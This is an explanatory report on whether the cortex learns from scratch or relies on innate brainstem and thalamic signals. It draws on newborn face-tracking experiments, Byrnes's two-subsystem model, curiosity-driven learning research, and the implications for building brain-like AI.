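# Does cortical learning depend on innate signals from the brainstem and thalamus?

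## The question and the brain structures it concerns

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and it does most learned perception, planning and language. It has had very little to learn from at birth, yet newborns already behave selectively. In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) moved patterns past forty infants with a median age of nine minutes. The infants followed a proper face more than a scrambled one or a blank. In *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, Morton and Johnson (1991) argue that what an infant learns about faces does not influence where it looks until about two months of age. If they are right, something other than learned recognition made the newborns turn their heads, and this determined what visual input their cortex received next.

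This report asks whether the cortex could have become capable without the help of innate signals, which come mainly from subcortical structures (those below the cortex). "Innate" here means only that the animal did not learn the signals from experience of the thing they concern. They may still depend on neural activity before birth.

### What moves a newborn, and what reaches its cortex

The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. In adults, the motor cortex sends commands through it to the muscles. Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* that the cortex does not yet send such commands in newborns. They argue that brainstem networks produce newborns' movements, and that cortical control begins to emerge between three and six months. Some of their best evidence comes from experiments that stimulated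 the motor cortex of kittens directly. Before 60 days of age, the current produced movement at only 5% of electrode sites; by 81 to 90 days, the figure was about 67%. The human evidence is less direct. A cortical stroke often paralyses an adult at once, but a similar stroke around birth causes no detectable motor disability at the time, and the disabling effects typically appear only after six months or more.

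Two groups of developmental researchers published objections, and Blumberg and Adolph (2023) replied in *Infant action and cognition*. The critics think the cortex may influence eye movements weakly from the start and more strongly with age. Even on that view, the brainstem has most of the control over eye movements early on.

The superior colliculus, whose counterpart in birds is the optic tectum, forms the roof of the midbrain, the uppermost part of the brainstem. It receives signals from the eyes, ears and skin and arranges them in maps that line up with one another. According to *Emergent Aspects of the Integration of Sensory and Motor Functions*, a sight and a sound from the same event converge on the same point of a map of movements, so the animal can turn straight towards the event. An unlearned turn of this kind is called an orienting reflex. Blumberg and Adolph report that in two-day-old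 kittens, stimulating the colliculus already moves the eyes, limbs, neck, whiskers and ears, at an age when the motor cortex can do almost nothing.

In primates, the colliculus probably depends on the cortex for much of its visual input, rather than being a complete visual system running in parallel. Roughly 90% of the eye's output cells connect to the lateral geniculate nucleus, the main visual relay to the cortex. Only 5–10% connect directly to the colliculus, which also receives visual signals from the cortex. In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) temporarily silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus in two adult macaques while recording from 115 visually responsive neurons in the colliculus. The average visual response fell from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes per second, but the bursts that accompany eye movements remained.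 So the adult monkey's colliculus gets nearly all its visual drive through the cortex. A newborn's might depend less on the cortex, because its cortical route is still immature, but that needs separate evidence.

The lateral geniculate nucleus is part of the thalamus, a paired structure deep in the brain that relays signals from every sense except smell to the cortex. *Developmental emergence of first- and higher-order thalamic neuron molecular identities* distinguishes first-order nuclei, which pass signals from the sense organs to the primary sensory areas, from higher-order nuclei, which forward the output of one cortical area to another. Higher-order nuclei make up most of the thalamus.

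The pulvinar is the largest thalamic nucleus in primates. In *Pulvinar subdivisions and connectivity patterns across primate species*, Soares, Correia and colleagues (2026) describe its inputs from the colliculus and the retina, and its two-way connections with most of the cortex. One chain of neurons runs from the colliculus through the pulvinar to MT, a cortical area that processes motion, bypassing the lateral geniculate nucleus. People who propose that the midbrain instructs the infant cortex usually have this route in mind. Its exact wiring is still disputed. In marmosets, one subdivision of the pulvinar receives signals from the retina but none from the colliculus.

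The hypothalamus, a small region below the thalamus, regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones, and contains circuits for social drives. In an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, the researcher Adam Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when mice are reunited.

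### Learning from scratch

Much of the argument depends on a definition from *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026) by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In his sense, a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs initially help the animal no more often than chance and become helpful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network with random starting weights fits this definition. So does a memory system, which is useless until it has stored something to recall.

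Under this definition, the genome can still specify the rule by which connections change, the rule for what signals to send given the present connections, the large-scale wiring, and how fast each area learns at each age, so the cortex is not a blank slate. Byrnes says that even 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would fit the definition, though he doubts there are so many. The definition rules out useful content that exists before any learning, such as a patch of cortex that already picks out faces and makes the infant look at them.

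The definition therefore allows any amount of innate structure but no innate competence. This is slightly awkward, because a cortex whose architecture made it nearly certain to learn to recognize faces after an hour's exposure would count as learning from scratch, though many people would rather call it prepared.

A cortex that learns from scratch could still be competent in a young infant, because by three months an infant has had about four million waking seconds of experience, and some learning may begin in the womb. The idea is also compatible with change in the brainstem. The colliculus can realign its maps when an animal wears prism glasses, but Byrnes guesses that this adjustment involves perhaps eight variable quantities, whereas a learning system of the kind he has in mind may have millions.

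### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch. The striatum is a group of nuclei involved in choosing actions, and the cerebellum helps coordinate movement. He calls these structures the Learning Subsystem and says they make up more than 90% of human brain volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which runs inborn reactions and sends the signals that shape what the Learning Subsystem learns.

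This is a hypothesis about function, and anatomists have not adopted it as a standard division of the brain. Byrnes argues that adult cortex handles vision, speech and movement with tissue that looks broadly similar throughout, which one learning algorithm with different inputs would explain. He also argues that a genome of under a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection of the roughly 50 billion granule cells in the human cerebellum, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals. If their local wiring is random, whatever receives their output has to learn how to use it. This seems a good argument about the cerebellum but a weaker one about the cortex, where random wiring among neighbouring cells is compatible with innate order among whole areas. Byrnes himself puts most weight on having spent years explaining facts about the brain under this assumption without reaching a dead end, which is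 harder for an outsider to assess.

He is unsure how many neuroscientists would agree. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker probably would not, since they expect the cortex to have evolved specialised modules. Marblestone is sympathetic but concedes in *Asterisk* that the theory's details are far from validated.

The thalamus fits neither subsystem neatly. Byrnes says it does not learn entirely from scratch and regards it largely as a component of the cortex's own learning machinery. So if the cortex stops learning when researchers disable part of the thalamus, they may have removed an innate signal that guides learning, or they may have damaged the learning machinery itself.

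### Four jobs and three strengths of need

"Innate scaffolding" covers all the innate signals that might help a cortex learn, and these do at least four different jobs. One is selecting the cortex's input. *Functional Implications of the Prosomeric Brain Model* observes that pointing both eyes at a target selects the signal that the cortex then learns from. Morton and Johnson give newborns' interest in faces only this role, as an early bias in attention that directs later learning.

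A teaching signal is a reward, an error or a label that comes from outside the learning system and changes what the system learns from the input it already has. A brain may use many teaching signals at once. According to Marblestone's essay, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre.

Scaffolding might also gate plasticity, controlling when and where connections can change. Higher-order thalamic nuclei might do this. *Higher-order thalamocortical circuits are specified by embryonic cortical progenitor types* describes their feedback to lower cortical areas, which researchers suspect influences plasticity in the connections that bring in sensory signals. Such a gate need not carry information about what the cortex should learn.

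The remaining job is to provide activity before birth, when there is little outside world to learn from. *More Than a Small Brain* describes how the spinal cord generates the first movements of rodent embryos, and how sensations from those movements strengthen the first loops between sensing and acting. A similar process continues after birth in rats, which are born very immature. Blumberg and Adolph write that an eight-day-old rat's brainstem produces hundreds of thousands of twitches a day during active sleep. Each twitch sends feedback to the motor cortex, which works as a sensory area at that age. The motor cortex uses this feedback to form a map of the body, which lays the foundation for its later map of movements.

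Evidence that innate signals play one role in learning is not evidence that they play another. For example, an infant could have an inborn tendency to look at faces but no inborn reward for seeing them. The distinction also matters to engineers, because well-chosen training videos might replace an orienting reflex, but it is not obvious that they could replace a gate on plasticity.

There is a further ambiguity in the word "needs". To say that the cortex needs scaffolding could mean any of these:

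1. Without it, the cortex never becomes capable, however much experience it gets.
2. Without it, the cortex becomes capable only with far more data.
3. The cortex becomes capable either way, but what it learns is different.

The first two claims are hard to separate in animal experiments, since an animal that fails after a few weeks might have succeeded after several years. The third is the most modest claim and perhaps the easiest to believe. Marblestone uses it in *Asterisk* to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception, although the two species' learning systems have much the same structure. "Capable" is also ambiguous. It could refer to recognising an object from a new angle or to planning a journey, and a result about one may be weak evidence about the other.

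### Three positions

Byrnes argues that the cortex learns from scratch, guided by innate subcortical circuits. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist who models the cortex, also holds that it learns from scratch, and Byrnes notes that O'Reilly cites Morton and Johnson's work in support. People who hold this view can accept that a great deal of behaviour is inborn, provided that the cortex is not its source.

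A second school holds that newborns have innate knowledge. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants begin with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and number, among other things, and that adults still rely on it. Giorgio Vallortigara, who studies newly hatched chicks, also thinks that animals start life with expectations about objects and living things. In *Face detection mechanisms*, he and Dmitry Kobylkov argue that newborns may detect the arrangement of a face itself, and note that innate recognition of visual objects is not rare among animals. If the detector is subcortical, this is compatible with a cortex that learns. The conflict is over whether the innate knowledge is continuous with adult thought. Blumberg and Adolph argue that if the brainstem produces a newborn's movements, then either the knowledge behind them is subcortical, and so not continuous with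 adult cognition, or the movements are poor evidence of knowledge.

Others expect general learning to need little innate guidance. Justin Wood, who raises chicks in controlled visual environments, and Michael Arcaro and Margaret Livingstone, who study the visual cortex of monkeys, emphasise the structure of experience. Objects move smoothly and faces often appear in the same part of the visual field, so a learner with little built in beyond rough sensory maps could develop what look like specialised abilities. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) analysed brain scans from 101 awake two-month-olds who had looked at pictures from 12 categories. High-level visual cortex already grouped the pictures by category, in a pattern resembling that of an artificial network. This fits the learning view because it suggests that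 a learner could extract such categories from the statistics of visual input. But orienting reflexes had guided the infants' gaze for two months, so the scans cannot show that the cortex developed these categories without innate guidance.

### Why it matters for copying the cortex

Byrnes divides the construction of brain-like AGI into understanding the parts that learn from scratch, understanding the rest, and then building and training the system. He expects the learning algorithm to be far simpler than anything it eventually learns, which makes it an attractive thing to copy. Whether it would be enough is the open question. (It is a question about one route to AGI. Marblestone allows in *Asterisk* that if large language models turn out to suffice, a theory of how the brain steers its own learning has little to say about AI safety.)

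If the cortex never becomes capable without scaffolding, a perfect copy of its algorithm will do nothing of interest until someone also works out the relevant innate circuits, and the brainstem and hypothalamus contain many candidates. If scaffolding only reduces the amount of data the cortex needs, a builder with enough recordings and computing power can do without it. If it mainly determines what the cortex learns, the copy will work, but what it comes to know and pursue will depend on the inputs and rewards its builders supply in place of those evolution provided.

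## Theoretical arguments that a cortex needs innate guidance

Byrnes and Marblestone both think that a cortex needs innate guidance. Byrnes suspects that a cortex-like learner with no early guidance would never become generally capable. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) made the more modest claim that guidance lets a brain learn what it needs from less data. Both arguments rest mainly on reasoning about any learner that starts with no useful knowledge.

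### The bootstrapping argument

Byrnes argues that a learning system needs a built-in curiosity drive at first, because it has not yet learned that exploring helps. An artificial system that already knows a great deal about the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information and follow up surprises even without such a drive, because experience has taught it to. Byrnes expects that a builder could switch off the drive once the system was competent.

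Byrnes then argues that curiosity alone would probably not be enough, because it has no direction. A curious system might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, or ignore the world and simulate Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule and produce endlessly complicated patterns. To learn what humans know, it would also need a push towards people, speech and technology, at least early on. Byrnes thinks the human brainstem provides such a push towards faces and speech sounds, though he is not certain that an AGI would need one.

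The contrast between expert and beginner seems sound, but it matters only for a learner that chooses its own input. A network needs no motive to get better at predicting a video that someone else selected. Byrnes accepts this distinction and points out that people do not spend all day in dark rooms, as they might if their only motive were to avoid prediction errors. A curiosity drive would therefore be an addition to the learning rule.

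It is less clear that the drive has to come from the brainstem. Any reward for curiosity must depend partly on what the cortex has already learned. Byrnes grants that forebrain signals feed into the calculation of reward, and that the choice of which connected region to credit can be somewhat arbitrary. So the bootstrapping argument supports the claim that the motive to explore is innate more strongly than the claim that it is subcortical.

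### Curiosity without direction

Whether a curious learner gets stuck on useless patterns depends on what its curiosity rewards. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) compare several rewards in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*. The simplest is the learner's current prediction error, which stays high forever when the learner watches random noise. Another is novelty, which they define as one divided by the square root of the number of times the learner has tried an action in a given situation. Noise keeps this reward high too, because it keeps producing situations the learner has never met. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), a television in a maze drastically slowed the learning of curiosity-driven agents.

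A better reward is learning progress, the fall in prediction error that follows new experience:

progress = error of the old model − error of the updated model

A learner makes no lasting progress on random noise or on anything it has already mastered. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses this idea and cites evidence that people monitor their own learning progress when they explore. Kim and colleagues found that a progress-driven agent attended to objects that moved like animals or people, although it had no built-in preference for them. Some of the social attention that Byrnes attributes to the brainstem might therefore come from a good curiosity signal.

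But a learner that follows its own progress would find Byrnes's examples harder to ignore than noise. Rule 110 contains no randomness, so the learner could keep making progress on it for a very long time, and clouds are partly predictable. Kim and colleagues did not test such a case, because everything in their virtual world that was not lifelike was motionless, repetitive or random. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that learning progress cannot exclude tasks that are learnable but pointless, such as arranging silverware in slightly different ways. They had a language model judge which tasks people would find interesting, and this worked better than learning progress alone. Their result supports Byrnes's claim that curiosity benefits from outside direction, although the direction came from human writing and not from anything like an innate circuit.

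Learning to predict patterns that look useless may also help a learner with other tasks. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on patterns from cellular automata, the family of systems that includes Rule 110, before training them on text. This improved the models' later predictions of text by up to 6%, and it helped more than the same amount of initial training on ordinary text. The models may have learned something general about how to infer a hidden rule from examples. However, each pattern came from a different random rule, and the researchers ended this phase after a small fraction of the total training. A learner that chose one automaton and never moved on to anything else would probably gain much less.

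An infant could hardly stay distracted forever, because it gets hungry and tired and other people pick it up. Hunger is itself an innate signal, so this reply partly supports Byrnes's point. Endless distraction seems a more serious danger for software with no body or caregivers.

### Can other people supply the right data?

Infants may not need an innate mechanism to direct them towards people, because people come to them. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack (2020), in *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, note that a newborn mainly sees what its caregivers bring into view. They cite recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by children aged 1 to 24 months, in which a face or hand appeared in about a quarter of views. In the first year, the faces belonged to only a few people and were usually close, with both eyes visible, which makes them very good training images. Parents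 also draw infants' attention to objects and exaggerate their own speech and actions.

Parents' help is a good reply to the claim that an undirected infant would never encounter the right data. But a face can be in view while the infant looks at the lamp behind it. Parents also adjust their behavior to the infant's responses, so an infant who showed no interest in faces might get less help. And if parents' attentiveness is itself partly innate, the species still depends on innate guidance, even if the infant's cortex gets that guidance from the parents.

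A cortex might also learn little from the right data without a signal that activates learning. In the University of Cambridge's *Eye contact helps infants tune in to speakers brainwaves and learn language* (2026), Professor Leong says that cues such as eye contact activate learning as well as focusing attention. If so, an infant might learn less from the same speech without eye contact. This would not show that the response to eye contact is innate, because infants could learn from experience that eye contact usually precedes something worth attending to.

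Language is a useful test case. A household dog hears much of the same speech as a child but never learns to talk, so the child must bring something that the dog lacks. Reynolds (2026), in *An attentional-bias account of language emergence*, argues that this is a bias rather than specialised machinery for grammar. On his account, evolution led humans to treat speech addressed to them, with its eye contact and rhythm, as especially reliable evidence. He proposes three tests, including a study of newborns' preferences and a simulation that varies the strength of the bias. Until someone runs them, there is reason for caution, because *What animals can tell us about attentional prerequisites of language acquisition* finds significant gaps between the existing evidence and the popular view that uniquely human forms of attention get language started.

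### The addressing problem

Byrnes argues that an innate reaction needs its own sensory detector, outside the system that learns. For example, if infants have an innate tendency to turn towards faces, something must detect the face before they turn. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, it cannot do this at first. Some of its neurons will later represent faces, but which ones will depend on their initial connections and on what the infant has seen. The genome therefore cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the circuit that turns the head.

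One of Byrnes's examples is a mouse's flight from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. He places both the detector and the escape circuit in the brainstem. If he is right, brains should process the same sense in two places, and they often do. Mammals process vision in the superior colliculus as well as the visual cortex, and taste in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, as well as the cortex. In fruit flies, smell signals go both to the main learning centre and to a region called the lateral horn. In *The Accidental Mind*, David Linden treats such duplication as an example of clumsy evolutionary design, but Byrnes thinks a sensible engineer would do the same.

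This is probably the most convincing of the theoretical arguments, but its conclusion is fairly narrow. It implies that the detector does not learn from scratch, but not that the detector lies below the cortex. A small prewired patch of cortex would also work, and people who think the cortex contains innate modules expect that. The problem may also be avoidable. Areas that respond to faces develop in similar places in different people, for reasons that Marblestone and colleagues described as unknown, so the genome could specify a connection from that general region without identifying particular neurons. However, such a connection would not help a newborn and might carry only a crude signal later.

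The same difficulty arises when an innate reaction must respond to a learned idea. People can flinch when someone tells them there is a spider on their back, although no innate circuit recognises the word "spider". Marblestone explained Byrnes's proposed solution in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). A crude detector makes a person flinch when something small and dark skitters towards them. Another group of neurons receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch. It keeps responding to the cortical neurons that improve its prediction and stops responding to the rest. Since some of the useful neurons represent spiders in general, the word alone can eventually trigger the prediction.

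Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors, and according to Asterisk he thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them. They would let the brain find the spider neurons by learning, so the genome would not have to specify their location. But this learning can start only after an innate detector has produced some flinches to predict.

### Bootstrap cost functions

A cost function is a measure of error that a learning system adjusts its connections to reduce. Machine learning researchers often use one simple cost function for a whole network, such as the error in predicting the next word. Marblestone and colleagues proposed that the brain has many cost functions, which differ between areas and change as the brain develops. They saw no reason to expect a general-purpose algorithm, however powerful, to learn from raw experience the particular things that humans need to know, in the order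 they need them. Some important features of the world produce only weak statistical patterns. For example, a small shift in someone's gaze barely alters an image but can reveal what the person is thinking about.

As a remedy, Marblestone and colleagues propose "bootstrap cost functions", rough innate heuristics that help an area learn one thing so that it can then learn something harder. An area might first learn to detect faces from a rule as simple as two dots above a line. It could then learn to distinguish facial expressions using error signals from areas that process social rewards. Marblestone and colleagues compare this to ducklings, which learn what their parent looks like and then use that memory to develop other skills such as foraging. Indigo buntings similarly memorise the stars before they leave the nest and later navigate by them.

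These birds show that evolution can arrange learning in stages, but they are weak evidence that a series of innate objectives trains the human cortex. Marblestone and colleagues conceded that it was far from established which brain processes result from optimising cost functions. They also left open how an innate detector would influence the cortex. It might send rewards or labels, which would be teaching signals, or it might only bias the cortex's input.

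Marblestone has since adopted Byrnes's two-subsystem model, which is more specific about where the objectives come from. The Steering Subsystem computes them using its own senses, and Thought Assessors connect them to learned concepts. Marblestone told Patel that evolution may have built many such objectives and switched them on at different stages of development. He also agreed with Patel's suggestion that this would help explain how a small genome can produce an intelligent brain, since a rule for giving rewards can be as short as a line of code.

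He cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Neurons that have to connect to particular partners without learning probably need distinctive molecules, so this variety suggests a lot of specialised innate wiring. But these regions also control breathing, hormones and reflexes, which would need specialised wiring even if the regions didn't guide learning in the cortex.

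Songbirds provide better evidence of internal teaching. Marblestone describes in Asterisk how a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the memorised version, and these error signals subside when it sings to a mate. The bird's brain clearly trains itself in stages against an internal standard, but it has to learn that standard, so the innate contribution is the instinct to copy and the control over when to practise.

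### How much data a crude detector could save

The saving depends on how common faces are and how often the detector responds to faces and to other things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that faces fill 5% of the places an infant could look next, and that a crude detector draws the infant's eyes to 80% of the faces and 10% of everything else. Out of 1,000 possible glances, the detector would trigger 40 of the 50 that land on faces and 95 of the 950 that don't. About 30% of the resulting 135 fixations (pauses of the eyes on a target) would be on faces. The infant would therefore need about 3,400 fixations to see 1,000 examples of faces, compared with 20,000 if it looked around at random.

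The table repeats the calculation for targets that are more and less common, with the same detector.

| Share of possible glances that show the target | Share of fixations on the target, with the detector | Fixations for 1,000 examples, at random | Fixations for 1,000 examples, with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73% | 4,000 | 1,400 |
| 5% | 30% | 20,000 | 3,400 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 10,000,000 | 1,250,000 |

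The saving is at most a factor of eight, the ratio of 80% to 10%, and it shrinks as the target becomes more common. If caregivers raised the share of faces from 5% to 25%, the saving would fall from a factor of about six to about three.

The absolute numbers matter more than the ratios. An infant making two fixations a second would make 20,000 in under three hours, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of hours it spends awake in its first three months. So a detector for something as common as faces would make little difference to whether the infant eventually learned about them, though it might matter a great deal if the infant had to recognise its mother on the first day. For the rarest target in the table, the detector would reduce the time needed from about 1,400 hours of random looking to around 170. On these numbers, the case for innate guidance is strongest for things that are rare or that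 an animal must learn quickly.

The example also assumes that checking a possible target takes no time. The detector has to assess 25,000 possible glances to produce those 3,400 fixations, so it must examine much of the visual field at once, before the eyes move.

### When a learner can outdo its detector

Marblestone and colleagues argue that a cortex trained by a crude detector can outperform it by using different cues. They point to a computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, which used motion to find hands and then learned to recognise them by their appearance and position relative to the body. Each cue could then correct mistakes made with the others.

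Whether this works depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the mistakes of the detector in the example are unrelated to anything else about the image. Every kind of face then gets labeled as a face 80% of the time, and every other kind of object 10% of the time. Most of the face labels are wrong, but with enough examples a learner can still detect the difference between the two rates and separate faces from other objects almost perfectly.

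Real mistakes would probably be more systematic. An electrical socket can look like two dots above a line, so the detector might label sockets as faces every time, and it might nearly always miss faces in profile. More examples would only make the learner more confident that sockets are faces. The learner would need independent evidence to correct this, such as the fact that sockets never speak or move.

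The consequences also depend on what the detector does. If it only directs the eyes, the infant sees too many sockets and too few profiles, but its cortex receives no signal that puts them in the wrong categories. If it gives a reward for looking at faces, the infant could learn that sockets are not faces and still find them rewarding to look at.

These arguments show that an innate detector would reduce the data needed for learning, and therefore why evolution might have favoured one, but they cannot establish that the brain contains one. A parent who leans over a cot also increases the share of faces in what an infant sees, and a newborn's poor eyesight may help by leaving nearby faces clearer than the distant background. The theoretical arguments do not rule out these alternatives or better forms of curiosity, so they do not show that a cortex needs an innate detector.

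## What newborn humans attend to before they have learned

An innate face detector would save an infant time. Some of the best evidence on whether infants have one comes from babies tested within an hour of birth, who have had almost no chance to learn what a face looks like.

### Following a face in the first hour

Goren, Sarty and Wu reported that babies nine minutes old followed a face-like pattern more than a scrambled one. Most developmental psychologists ignored the finding because it did not fit what was known about older infants. One-month-olds looked equally long at intact and scrambled faces, and a preference appeared only at two months. Gradual learning could explain a preference that first appeared at two months, but not one that was present at birth, disappeared and then returned.

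Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) repeated the experiment in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* with 24 newborns, who were on average 37 minutes old. Each baby lay on the experimenter's lap under a large protractor while she slowly moved a white, head-shaped board to one side, about 20 cm from the baby's face. The board showed a normal face, a scrambled face or nothing. She had shuffled the boards and could see only their identical backs, so she could not favour one. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank through 21. Facial features therefore added 19 degrees even when scrambled, and arranging them as a face added only eight more.

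They then showed 41 other newborns a face, three dark squares in the positions of the eyes and mouth, the same squares upside down, and a face with its features in the wrong places. The babies' eyes followed the normal face further than the upside-down squares or the misplaced features, but their head turns did not differ. How far their eyes followed the upright squares was not reliably different from how far they followed the face or the upside-down squares. Psychologists often describe the newborn's idea of a face as three blobs. This experiment is compatible with that description but hardly establishes it.

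Very rapid learning seems unlikely to explain the preference. The delivery staff in the 1975 experiment wore partial face masks, and Morton and Johnson found that the preference did not grow with age over the first two hours. But infants start learning about faces soon afterwards. Slater (2000) cites several reports that newborns can tell their mother's face from a stranger's, so experiments on babies a few days old are weaker evidence of an unlearned preference.

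### CONSPEC and CONLERN

Morton and Johnson explained the disappearing preference by proposing two mechanisms. CONSPEC, named after "conspecifics" (members of the same species), contains unlearned information about the arrangement of a face and makes the infant turn towards anything that matches. CONLERN learns what faces look like from whatever the infant attends to. It need not be specialised for faces, because CONSPEC ensures that it receives plenty of them as input. Morton and Johnson suggested that CONSPEC is mainly subcortical, probably involving the superior colliculus, and that CONLERN is mainly cortical.

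The researchers based their evidence on two tasks. In one, they timed how long an infant looked at a single pattern straight ahead. In the other, a motor slowly rotated the infant's chair, so the infant had to keep turning to see the pattern. The results of the two tasks changed in opposite directions with age.

| Average age | Looking at a pattern straight ahead | Turning to keep a pattern in view |
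|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | No preference | Followed the face furthest |
| 10 weeks | Looked longest at the face | No preference |
| 19 weeks | Looked least at the face | No preference |

Morton and Johnson concluded that each task draws on a different mechanism, and that the cortex begins to inhibit the older mechanism in the second or third month. Greater sensitivity in the turning task would not alone explain the results, because the ten-week-olds showed no preference in that task. The 19-week-olds may have grown bored with drawings of faces, since infants of about that age preferred the face again when its features moved.

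Within the youngest group, infants aged 23 to 30 days still followed the face further than two of the three other patterns, but those aged 34 to 43 days showed no reliable preference. The claim that the early preference fades between four and six weeks is based on this difference. The younger subgroup had only 21 infants and the older one 17, so the timing is approximate.

One-month-olds may also fail the looking task simply because they miss how a figure's features are arranged. Maurer and Barrera noted that infants of this age rarely look inside a figure, even a face. This habit would not explain why the preference disappears from the turning task at ten weeks.

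The early mechanism that draws newborns to faces may keep working after it stops showing in behaviour. In *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences*, Stein, Peelen and Sterzer (2011) showed a face to one of an adult's eyes while patterns flashed to the other eye hid it from awareness. Upright faces became visible sooner than inverted ones, but this advantage shrank when the researchers reversed light and dark or lit the face from below. Newborns' preferences depend on similar cues. Stein and colleagues favour a subcortical explanation, but allow that cortical face areas might have acquired the same sensitivities under the early mechanism's influence.

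Morton and Johnson also left open how CONSPEC helps CONLERN. CONSPEC might only determine what the infant looks at, which they considered the simplest possibility. It might instead send a "learn now" signal whenever a face appears, or filter the information that reaches CONLERN. In *The two-process theory of face processing*, Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014) write that CONSPEC could be said to "tutor" CONLERN, but the process they describe is still selection of input. The infant experiments provide no evidence of a separate teaching signal.

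### A face, or a pattern with more at the top?

Newborns might prefer faces only because faces are easy for them to see. Their vision is so coarse that they see little more than large areas of light and dark. According to one early theory, they look at whatever has the most contrast at the scales they see best.

In a 1987 experiment, Kleiner separated how much contrast an image has at each scale from where its light and dark parts fall. She exchanged these properties between a face and a lattice, and showed the resulting images to 48 newborns. The amount of contrast explained most of their choices. But when a face and a hybrid image had the same contrast at every scale, the newborns spent 69% of their looking time on the face. Morton and Johnson took this as evidence that newborns have information about the structure of faces.

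Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002) pointed out in *Newborns' Preference for Faces* that the face in Kleiner's study also had more features in its upper half, while the hybrid was nearly symmetrical. They showed pairs of head-shaped outlines, each containing three black squares, to babies one to four days old.

| First pattern | Second pattern | Infants | Average looking time, first and second |
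|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares above one, not face-like | The same pattern upside down | 16 | 53.9 s and 37.6 s |
| Face-like | Two squares above one, not face-like | 15 | 41.1 s and 34.7 s (not reliably different) |
| Face-like, low in the outline | Upside-down face, high in the outline | 15 | 22.9 s and 44.2 s |

The first and third comparisons show that newborns can be attracted to a top-heavy pattern that doesn't look like a face, and can prefer one to a face-like arrangement. The second comparison is weaker evidence because 11 of the 15 infants looked more often at the face-like pattern, so a larger experiment might have found a modest preference for it. Turati and colleagues also acknowledged that a few days of seeing faces could have taught the infants to prefer top-heavy patterns, rather than that preference drawing them to faces.

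In *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, Simion and Di Giorgio (2015) describe further evidence against the idea that newborns have a face template. Newborns preferred a photograph of a scrambled face, with most of its features near the top, to a photograph of a normal face. They also preferred shapes with more elements at the wider end, as in a face. By three months, infants preferred a real face to a top-heavy scrambled one, so they had probably learned something more specific about faces by then.

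The best evidence against a purely top-heavy bias comes from reversing light and dark. A top-heavy pattern stays top-heavy after this change, so the reversal should make no difference if newborns respond only to top-heaviness. But *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli* (2005) reports that newborns preferred upright faces only when the areas around the eyes and mouth were darker than the rest. This would suit a detector adapted to faces lit from above, or to eyes looking at the infant. Simion and Di Giorgio reply that the reversal may have made the patterns harder to distinguish, since people tend to see dark regions as objects and light ones as background. A good test would be to reverse light and dark in top-heavy patterns that do not resemble faces and see whether newborns stop preferring those too.

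Others think newborns know more about faces than either account allows. Slater (2002) argues in *Visual perception in the newborn infant* that they represent a face in considerably more detail than three dots. Part of the evidence is that newborns prefer faces that adults find attractive. Johnson and colleagues reply that a detector for coarse, blurry faces could explain this preference.

Whether newborns prefer faces specifically or top-heavy patterns in general matters less for what their cortex learns than for what had to evolve. Most top-heavy, high-contrast things that come close to a newborn are probably faces, so either bias would bring faces into view. A general preference for top-heavy patterns, however, might be a by-product of seeing better in the upper visual field, and would then need no information about faces.

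### How strong the preference is

In *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026) tested far more infants than most newborn experiments include. They recruited 200 and obtained usable data from 130, whose average age was 33 hours. Each infant watched a silent 70-second video with a smiling woman on one side and swinging pendulum balls on the other. On average, the infants spent 54.75% of their looking time on the face.

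Girls spent 58.5% of their looking time on the face and boys 51.2%. The difference is 0.40 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen girl would show a stronger preference than a randomly chosen boy about 61% of the time. (The paper gives a test statistic of 33.56 for the overall face preference, apparently because it compared percentages with 0.5 instead of 50. The correct value is about 3, which is still statistically significant.)

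Khan and colleagues suggest that prenatal hormones may contribute to the sex difference, but girls might also mature faster, or respond more to some visual difference between the face and the pendulum. An earlier analysis of 20 experiments found no overall sex difference in newborns' attention to faces. But many of those experiments compared one face with another, and the analysis had little statistical power.

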